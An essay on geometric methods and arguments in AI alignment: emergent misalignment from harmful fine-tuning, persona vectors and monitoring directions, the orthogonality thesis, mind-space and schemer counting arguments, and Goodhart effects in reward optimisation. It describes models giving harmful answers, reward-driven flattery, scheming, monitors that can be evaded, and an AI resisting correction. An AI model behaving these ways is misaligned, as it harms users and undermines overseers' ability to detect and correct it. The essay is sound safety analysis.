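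A flexible map can do this because different inputs usually produce different activations. The map can use those differences to compute the algorithm's variables itself, then turn an edited variable into whatever activation produces the desired output. The nonlinear probe for disc colour in OthelloGPT had a milder version of this problem, since it could compute the colour from two other features. A linear map can also mislead, as dormant pathways show, but it can do much less of the computation itself.

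Wurgaft and colleagues reply that a researcher can limit the map by fitting it to activations that occur naturally. This rules out solutions that depend on activations far from any the model normally produces, but the curve could still join natural activations in the wrong order, since a smooth curve can pass through any list of points. The order of weekdays is known, and a held-out day could test the curve. For sycophancy, nobody knows in advance what the order should be or whether one curve would be enough, so a method flexible enough to find the right shape could also find a wrong one that looks convincing.

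## The claim that misalignment is a single direction

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), it did so 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a larger set of 48. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. They have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

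If every harmful fine-tune pushes a model along one shared direction, a developer could find that direction once, check each new model for movement along it, and subtract it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains how this could work. Insecure code contains nothing about whom an evil character would invite to dinner, so if a model gives such answers after training on it, the model must already have been able to give them. Fine-tuning only has to make them more likely. One way is to add the same vector b to the residual stream on every input, which even a simple LoRA adapter (a small set of extra trained weights) can learn to do. If b = αv, where v is the direction of an evil persona, then the training has the same effect as steering with v, and subtracting αv would undo it exactly.

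This plan works only if the direction is the same for datasets the developer has never seen, and if it accounts for most of the harmful behavior and little other behavior.

### Directions shared by different fine-tunes

Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuned models as the difference between the model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues also suppressed misalignment in one model using a direction from another.

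The cosines alone are weaker evidence than they seem. Each direction comes from comparing harmful text with harmless text in a copy of the same original model. The original model presumably already represented the two kinds of text differently, and a light fine-tune may leave that difference unchanged. The directions would then agree because the models started from the same checkpoint, regardless of what each fine-tune changed. One could test this by computing the same direction in the original model from the same answers.

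The suppression across models is better evidence, because it shows that the direction affects behaviour. But the representation of misalignment could still be richer than one direction. In the earlier toy model of refusal, removing any one of a range of directions stopped the model from refusing.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for shared directions with a sparse autoencoder. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on eight kinds of bad advice, then ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million latents by how much more active each had become. They steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment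 in the fine-tuned models. This supports the plan more directly, because the datasets included code as well as advice. But the other nine latents also had strong effects, so a developer who monitored only the toxic persona latent could miss a model that relied on the others.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant axis

Chen and colleagues (2025) started from named traits instead of misaligned models. They prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and used the difference in activations as a "persona vector" (as described by Beckmann and Butlin). They built vectors for seven traits, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination, in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The further fine-tuning moved a model along one of these vectors, the more the model tended to show that trait.

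The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two ways to use these vectors for monitoring. A developer can measure the model's activations along a vector after it has processed a prompt but before it answers, or flag training examples whose activations along the vector differ from the model's own. These measurements don't separate the traits cleanly, though, because the vectors tend to shift together during fine-tuning.

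In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model has moved from its usual persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, and averaged the activations for each character. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance among the characters. The dimension that accounted for the most variance ran from characters such as ghosts and bards to ones such as evaluators and consultants, who resemble a normal AI assistant. The Assistant axis is the model's average activation as itself minus its average activation across the characters, and it points in a similar direction to that dimension.

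Models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. To test whether this drift matters for safety, Lu and colleagues gave a model a character in one turn and a harmful request in the next. The model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second (absolute correlation 0.39 to 0.52), explaining about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end rarely gave harmful answers. But the "angel" and "demon" characters were about equally far from that end, and models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Position on the axis can therefore show that a model has left its usual persona, but not whether the new one is dangerous.

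Lu and colleagues also used the axis to intervene, with a method called activation capping. For a unit vector v along the axis and a chosen floor τ, it replaces h with

h − min(v·h − τ, 0) v.

With a floor of 5, capping adds 3v when the reading is 2 and nothing when it is 6. Capping several layers cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability benchmarks. That figure may be optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor using the same tests. The floor was also close to the average reading for ordinary Assistant answers, so capping would alter many harmless answers. Lu and colleagues call the assumption of a linear direction for the Assistant persona "likely flawed".

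### Advice and code give different directions

Li and colleagues tested whether misalignment directions remain similar when the training data has a different format. They rewrote some datasets so that, for example, bad medical advice appeared inside a Python function. They also used a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. This dataset is harmless but causes emergent misalignment. For each pair of datasets, the table shows the cosine between the directions from the two models trained on them.

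| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
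| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The direction for medical advice in a chat was closer to the direction for harmless tastes in a chat than to the direction for the same medical advice in code. Format therefore seems to have a large effect on the direction. Changing only the format also reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction increased it to 15.28%. A comparison with random directions would help show whether the increase was specific to the insecure-code direction or came from disturbing the model. Either way, a developer who removed the direction found in a code-trained model would have more than tripled this model's rate of misaligned answers.

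These cosines don't rule out a smaller shared component. Suppose the first coordinate represents a toxic persona, and the directions from advice and code are (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Both contain the persona, but their cosine is only 0.1, and projecting the code direction out of the advice direction removes only a tenth of the persona. A shared component like this could reconcile the low cosines with the toxic persona latent that Wang and colleagues found after training on both advice and code. The developer would then have to isolate the shared coordinate, because a difference in means would consist mostly of the other coordinates.

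### Predicting misalignment from distance

Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Using the original model, they measured each prompt's distance from the training data as 1 minus the cosine between its activation and the average activation of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for evilness from 0 to 100.

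Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers. The average Spearman rank correlation over 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73. It was −0.07 with answers from the original models.

This rival account is also geometric, and the size of its headline result depends on several choices. Li and colleagues report the layer with the best correlation for each combination, although they found the same pattern at many other layers. They also sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 before computing the correlation, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the relationship is roughly linear, a correlation of about −0.23 across individual prompts would become −0.73 across groups of 20. Distance may therefore predict risk well for broad groups of prompts but poorly for individual ones.

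The choice of distance measure can matter too. For Gemma 3 27B trained on insecure code, replacing cosine distance with straight-line distance reversed the sign of the correlation. In that model, straight-line distance mostly measured the length of the activation.

GPT-5.4's scores correlated at 0.60 with human scores on a sample of 200 answers. Random errors in its scores would usually weaken the link between distance and evilness, but a consistent bias could create one, for instance if it scored free-form advice more harshly than short factual answers. Prompts near the three advice datasets were more open-ended, which also gives a model more opportunity to say something harmful. Li and colleagues found no strong link of this kind for insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain all of their results.

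Distance and direction could both be part of the explanation. Fine-tuning could push activations along a persona direction by an amount that shrinks as prompts get further from the training data. Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation partly because models told to be evil by a system prompt showed no correlation with distance on average (−0.08). But the models differed widely. For Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, while for Gemma it was +0.69 with the prompt and −0.84 after fine-tuning. An evil system prompt also applies to every question, whereas fine-tuning might bring out the same persona only on questions similar to the training data.

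Paraphrasing a question or adding random tokens to the end often changed how evil the answers were, but distance predicted these changes poorly. The most reliable predictor was a direction, fitted to the fine-tuned model's evilness scores after subtracting the training average from the original model's activations. Readings along this direction had correlations of 0.33 to 0.75 with evilness on the edited prompts. But the direction is specific to each model and dataset, and fitting it requires scores from the fine-tuned model, so it can't be used as a warning before training.

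### A persona subspace that exists before training

Nadaf looked for structure shared across domains in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference in each of four domains, including code. The average overlap between these persona subspaces was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80, but most of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

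Interventions provide better evidence that this structure matters:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the original model | up to 45.4% |

Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, as the model generated its answers, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. Either the trained model also expresses misalignment in other ways, or the later intervention was weaker. A developer who found the subspace in a finished model could not rely on removing it to eliminate the misalignment.

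The projection that prevented misalignment also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, including the reckless adviser in the training data. The subspace overlapped with the Assistant direction (average cosine 0.565), but removing that overlap from the subspace beforehand still gave 0.0% misaligned answers, so the result doesn't depend on the Assistant direction.

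Nadaf also compared how three harmful fine-tunes shifted the model's activations, which avoids the problem of comparing only harmful and harmless text. The shifts scored 0.90 on an index of how far they shared a direction, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Models trained on harmless advice would be a stricter baseline, because any training on advice might shift the activations in a similar way.

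In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested whether emergently misaligned models also share components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B, one each on medical, financial and sports advice. For each of 368 attention heads, they copied the fine-tuned head's output into the original model and measured how far this moved the activation towards the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five on this measure in all three models.

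Replacing each model's top five heads with the original ones reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. This is good evidence that the heads contribute to misalignment, though the test used only nine prompts. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism is specific to misalignment, because these heads might also rank highly after harmless fine-tuning.

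Neither set of results answers the objection about code. The three finished models that Nadaf compared were fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice, as were those in the study of attention heads. Li and colleagues also found similar directions for these kinds of data. Nadaf did fine-tune models on insecure code, but they gave misaligned answers only 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, less than the 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the security-course version. In each study, all the fine-tunes also started from one checkpoint, so the results give little evidence about whether a direction or head would play the same role in a model trained differently before fine-tuning.

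### What a monitor for one direction could catch

Monitoring one direction would probably catch a fine-tune similar to those used to find the direction, such as one on risky financial advice when the direction came from one on bad medical advice. It could also give an early warning. Wang and colleagues report that the toxic persona latent sometimes predicted misalignment before their tests of the model's answers detected it.

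The monitor could miss a model trained on data in another format, as the cosines for insecure code suggest. It would also reveal little about which behaviours had changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in 104 fine-tuned models. The usual misalignment score tracked the overall amount of change well. But among pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the usual eight questions, although they had become more discriminatory. Models with very different problems can likewise have the same reading along a single direction.

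Persona vectors have a similar problem when developers use them to screen training data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained models on false facts in two ways. One dataset came from instructions to assert the false fact, and the other described a world in which it was true. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, apparently because the model still believed the truth. Readings from eight persona vectors showed that both datasets contained falsehoods, but were too similar to show which was more harmful.

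Harmful fine-tuning may damage a model in ways that don't appear as a shift along a persona direction. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that such fine-tuning made models play characters more extremely and less consistently. They argue that the models' representations for telling characters apart deteriorate. If so, a monitor built on the original model's persona directions could become less accurate because of the training it was meant to check.

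Using the monitor's reading as a training target could also make a low reading poor evidence that the trait is absent. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues found the model came to represent a trait along other directions when they penalised movement along the trait's original direction. A developer could use the direction only for monitoring, and test it on fine-tunes that differ in both topic and format from those used to find it.

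## Geometric arguments about goals, rewards and possible minds

Researchers compute persona vectors from a model's activations. Some of the best-known arguments in AI alignment also use axes, distances and regions to describe goals or whole minds, but nobody has computed coordinates for these. To assess such an argument, we need to know what the points are, how distance or size is defined, and whether the conclusion depends on those definitions.

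### Intelligence and goals as "orthogonal axes"

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes". His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end.

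"Orthogonal" could mean several things here:

- Logical independence: every level of intelligence can occur with every goal.
- Statistical independence: learning how intelligent an agent is doesn't change the odds that it has a given goal.
- Perpendicularity: two vectors have an inner product of zero.

Bostrom's argument for the orthogonality thesis uses only logical independence. Goals have no natural order, so it isn't clear what an axis of goals would be, and the thesis would be the same if we drew the axes at 60 degrees. It doesn't imply that intelligence and goals have a correlation of about zero, though some commentators describe it that way. Suppose developers build 50 weak AI systems and 50 highly capable ones, and 40 of the weak ones and 5 of the capable ones have harmful goals. All four combinations exist, which is consistent with the thesis, but the share with harmful goals falls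 from 80% to 10% as capability rises. If we swap the numbers, the share rises from 10% to 80%, which is also consistent with the thesis.

The thesis counts against the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is good and then do it. If Hume was right that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, an agent could learn every moral fact without acting on any of them. Even if Hume was wrong, Bostrom argues, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. Bostrom also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a person who cares about future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This preference may be irrational, but the person could still plan brilliantly. Planning skill is enough to make a hostile AI dangerous, even if a critic defines intelligence to include moral insight.

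Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent any particular goal would be easy.

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, rejects the stronger claim that alignment techniques should work equally well for every goal. Pope argues that deep learning instils a behaviour much more easily when the training data contain many examples of it. Human text has many examples of people acting on human values, and roughly none of people devoted to duplicating a strawberry. This argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because it concerns which goals training tends to produce. But it conflicts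 with another remark in Bostrom's paper, that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

### The space of possible minds

Bostrom also asks readers to imagine a space of all possible minds, in which humans form one small cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would be close neighbours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that advanced AI will almost certainly end humanity, used a similar picture in a podcast that Pope quotes. He described the space as a giant sphere with all humans in "one tiny corner", and compared them to cars of the same model painted slightly different colours.

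Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* argues that if designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. A claim about every possible mind then has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has some property has that many chances to be true.

In this version, each point is a list of choices, and the argument doesn't need distances. It is a good warning against statements like "every AI will be kind", which a single exception would refute. But a large number of designs isn't evidence against every general claim. For example, every design made of a billion yes-or-no choices fits in a billion bits.

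To call the human region tiny, we also need a measure, which is a rule that assigns a size or probability to each set of minds. Suppose a mind is defined by 100 binary choices, and all humans agree on 90 of them. If every combination is equally likely, a random mind matches humans on those 90 with probability 2⁻⁹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁷. If training instead gives each of the 90 an independent 99% chance of matching humans, the probability is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. Only the measure changes between the two calculations, while the possible minds and the number of choices on which any two of them differ stay the same.

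In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose objected to calling mind space "enormously broad" and asked how anyone had established a non-arbitrary measure on it. A commenter in an older LessWrong discussion, *Seq Rerun The Design Space of Minds in General*, suggested it would be more useful to consider the set of AIs that humans could invent in the near term, but knew of no compelling argument about how far this set overlaps with the minds that evolution could produce.

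Pope's main objection is that the members of that smaller set, the powerful AIs that people could build soon, should lie near thin, twisted surfaces with vast gaps between them rather than fill a sphere. Real data in many dimensions almost always have this shape, and Pope expects the same of these AIs. Part of the evidence is that developers who only wanted better language models arrived at a method resembling the brain's, which Pope describes as mostly learning by prediction with some reinforcement. Researchers have also stitched together networks from separate training runs, and trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40. Most powerful models also learn from much the same human text. Pope concludes that future AIs will be more like humans than the size of mind space suggests.

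A reader replied that Yudkowsky's picture already had this thin structure, since cars that differ only in colour vary along three dimensions. The reader added that the picture would still be basically right if minds varied along 40 dimensions and humans along only three of them. Pope answered that the data mattered more than the dimensions. He argued that if training data determine most of what a mind is like, training an AI on human data can bring it close to humans in values and behaviour, even if its architecture isn't copied from the brain. He acknowledged that huge gaps remained between a language model's training data and whatever human brains learn from.

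The reader seems right that few dimensions don't imply similar minds. One number can determine whether an agent maximises or minimises something, so even a one-dimensional set can contain opposites. Distance between weights isn't a reliable guide to similarity either. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to be nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data, by rewarding them for failing on a separate set of examples. These networks' weights were usually quite close to those that ordinary training finds. Similar training doesn't guarantee similar values. The copy of GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code showed different values from the original, though the two shared almost all of their training.

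These objections don't affect Pope's point about data, which concerns which minds training makes likely and doesn't depend on a manifold. The same issue comes up when people count possible goals. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises an argument that AIs may become schemers, which pretend to be aligned while pursuing other goals. According to that argument, a schemer could have a wide variety of goals, while a non-schemer's must be benign. But counting goals is little help in estimating their probability unless training is about equally likely to produce each one.

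Defenders of such arguments reply that they do weight the possibilities, and that under any reasonable weighting most of the probability still falls on goals the developers didn't want. Opponents answer that by this reasoning deep learning should rarely generalise as intended, but it often does. Langosco and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence for both sides, showing that training can produce an unintended goal and that a small change to the data can greatly change how likely that is. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and it learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed this.

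Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares relies on theoretical arguments and parables instead of evidence. This is a strong objection to inferring the odds of catastrophe from the size of mind space, but a much weaker one to the modest conclusion that nothing guarantees an AI will have human-like values.

### Rewards as vectors

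In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding some of its actions, goals do have coordinates. The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It has a list of states, a list of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its expected return, J, is the average total reward, with rewards t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ, usually below 1:

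J = Σₜ γᵗ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ P(state s and action a at step t) R(s, a)

Let η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(state s and action a at step t), which is how often the policy takes action a in state s, counting later visits less. Changing the order of the sums gives

J = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ η(s, a) R(s, a) = η·R.

The return is exactly the dot product of a point η, given by the policy, and a vector, given by the reward function. The return rises as η moves in the direction of that vector. With finitely many states and actions, the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners come from policies that never choose at random.

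In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this shape to explain why optimising a proxy reward often helps at first and then does harm. They measure the angle between the proxy and the true reward after projecting out any part that can't affect the choice of policy, such as a constant added to every reward, which raises every policy's return equally. They prove that this angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

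Suppose a chatbot gives a single answer, which can be flattering, honest or useless. The visit frequencies are then the probabilities of the three answers, so the policies form a triangle. The proxy reward, based on user ratings, is (3, 2, −5) in that order, and the true reward is (2, 3, −5). Both lists sum to zero, so the projection leaves them unchanged. The cosine of the angle between them is 37/38, or about 0.97, so the angle is about 13 degrees. Training starts from equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

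| Stage of training | Flattering | Honest | Useless | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Useless answers reach zero | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 2.53 | 2.47 |
| Proxy fully optimised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

At first, the policy moves along (3, 2, −5), which improves both returns. Once useless answers reach zero, it has to follow the edge of the triangle in the direction (1, −1, 0). This replaces honest answers with flattering ones, and the true return falls as fast as the proxy return rises.

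More generally, the true return can fall along a boundary only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to that boundary. In the example, these angles are 13 and 7 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy return never rises faster, per unit of distance, later in the path than earlier. The path therefore turns further from the proxy's direction as it continues, and a smaller error in the proxy is enough to make the true return fall.

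A small angle between the proxy and the true reward makes a fall in true reward less likely, but the shape of the polytope also matters. The proxy (−3, 4, −1) is 70 degrees from the true reward, yet fully optimising it makes the chatbot always honest, which is the best possible result.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common such falls are in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random reward functions, which tend to be nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, and blended each pair to get proxies at a range of angles. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, while the number of states made no significant difference. The 19.3% figure includes falls of any size and comes from random rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often falls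 occur with rewards that developers choose carefully.

Their remedy is to stop training early. If θ is the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, training stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the projected proxy. In the chatbot example, with θ = 13 degrees, the threshold is 1.40 and the gain along the edge is 0.71, so training stops when it reaches the edge, with a true return of 2.47. But the rule can be very cautious, because it protects against every reward within the angle θ of the proxy. With the 70-degree proxy, it would stop training at a true return of 1.22, even though further training would reach 3. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments.

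The rule also requires a reliable bound on θ. For a real chatbot, a state is all of the text so far, and with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers. Nobody can list the visit frequencies for that many states, so developers would have to estimate the angle from samples, using some trustworthy but expensive way to measure the true reward. The angle also depends on the choice of inner product, as it does for activations. That choice doesn't affect the return η·R or whether two rewards rank all policies the same way.

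### Proxies that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) represent each state of the world as a point, given by a list of attributes that people care about. People's utility rises with every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. The AI optimises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the AI can always gain a little more proxy utility by lowering it further.

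Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four, and the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with high diversity and community well-being.

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
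|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The main theorem is a stronger result. Under two conditions, optimising any such proxy can eventually push utility below any given level. First, for every level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set, so that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The recommender doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it does. The theorem assumes that raising an attribute always uses more resources, but the recommender's sum of squares gets smaller as an attribute rises from −5 to 0.

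A simpler case does meet the conditions. Let utility be a + b, let the resource limit be eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2, and let the proxy be a alone. The world starts at (0, 0), with a utility of 0. The AI can't raise a above 0.693, and each tiny gain near that value requires a large drop in b. The final utility is −4.3 if b can fall to −5, and −99.3 if b can fall to −100. The first condition rules out resource limits like a + b ≤ 0, which would let the AI trade b for a at a constant rate forever without reducing utility.

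The theorem doesn't depend on angles, so a high cosine between the utility and proxy weight vectors doesn't prevent the harm. If utility is the sum of 100 attributes and the proxy leaves out one, the cosine is 0.995, but the conclusion still holds whenever the theorem's conditions are met. However, the theorem doesn't determine how soon the harm begins, and in the recommender example moderate optimisation was beneficial.

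Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. In the first, the AI keeps every omitted attribute fixed. Improving a suitable proxy then also improves utility, but it is hard to hold many attributes fixed when nobody has listed them. In the second, people keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves utility if the AI changes the world slowly enough and never wastes resources. Without the assumption about waste, the safest choice is to switch the AI off immediately. The second remedy also requires that people remain able to change the proxy, so it would fail if the AI resisted correction.

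### Should abstract arguments avoid spatial words?

One writer on LessWrong proposed not using words like "distance" and "orthogonal" to describe ideas that have no measured dimensions, and tried this for about a week. The writer worried that such words let people reason about an idea as if it were an object in space, without noticing the assumptions this adds. The writer made an exception for things that vary along a scale, such as how red a paint is.

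Several readers defended spatial language. One cited research in cognitive linguistics to argue that nearly all abstract thought relies on metaphors from physical experience, so avoiding them would make thinking worse. Another pointed out that people are unusually good at remembering and reasoning about where things are. A third recommended keeping the words but using them strictly, and speaking of distance only where there is a rule for measuring it.

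Replacing geometric terms doesn't always help. Writers often substitute "uncorrelated" for "orthogonal", but that would turn Bostrom's thesis into a statistical claim he didn't make. "Independent" is better, though it leaves open whether the independence is logical, causal or statistical.

Inventing a measurement can also hide a choice. In the same discussion, a reader suggested measuring how aligned two agents are by having each rank all possible futures and computing the correlation between the rankings. One such correlation takes the number of pairs of futures that both agents put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Suppose a person ranks a cure for cancer first, no change second and human extinction last, while an AI ranks the cure first, extinction second and no change last. They agree on two pairs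 out of three, so the score is +1/3, even though the AI prefers human extinction to no change. The score would also change if we split "no change" into ten slightly different futures, just as the size of the human region changes with the measure on minds.

The strict approach seems best because it keeps the useful cases. The claim that two rewards are 13 degrees apart is precise once we have chosen the inner product. Someone who says that human-like minds occupy a tiny region of mind space should be able to name a way of producing minds and estimate how often it would produce a human-like one.
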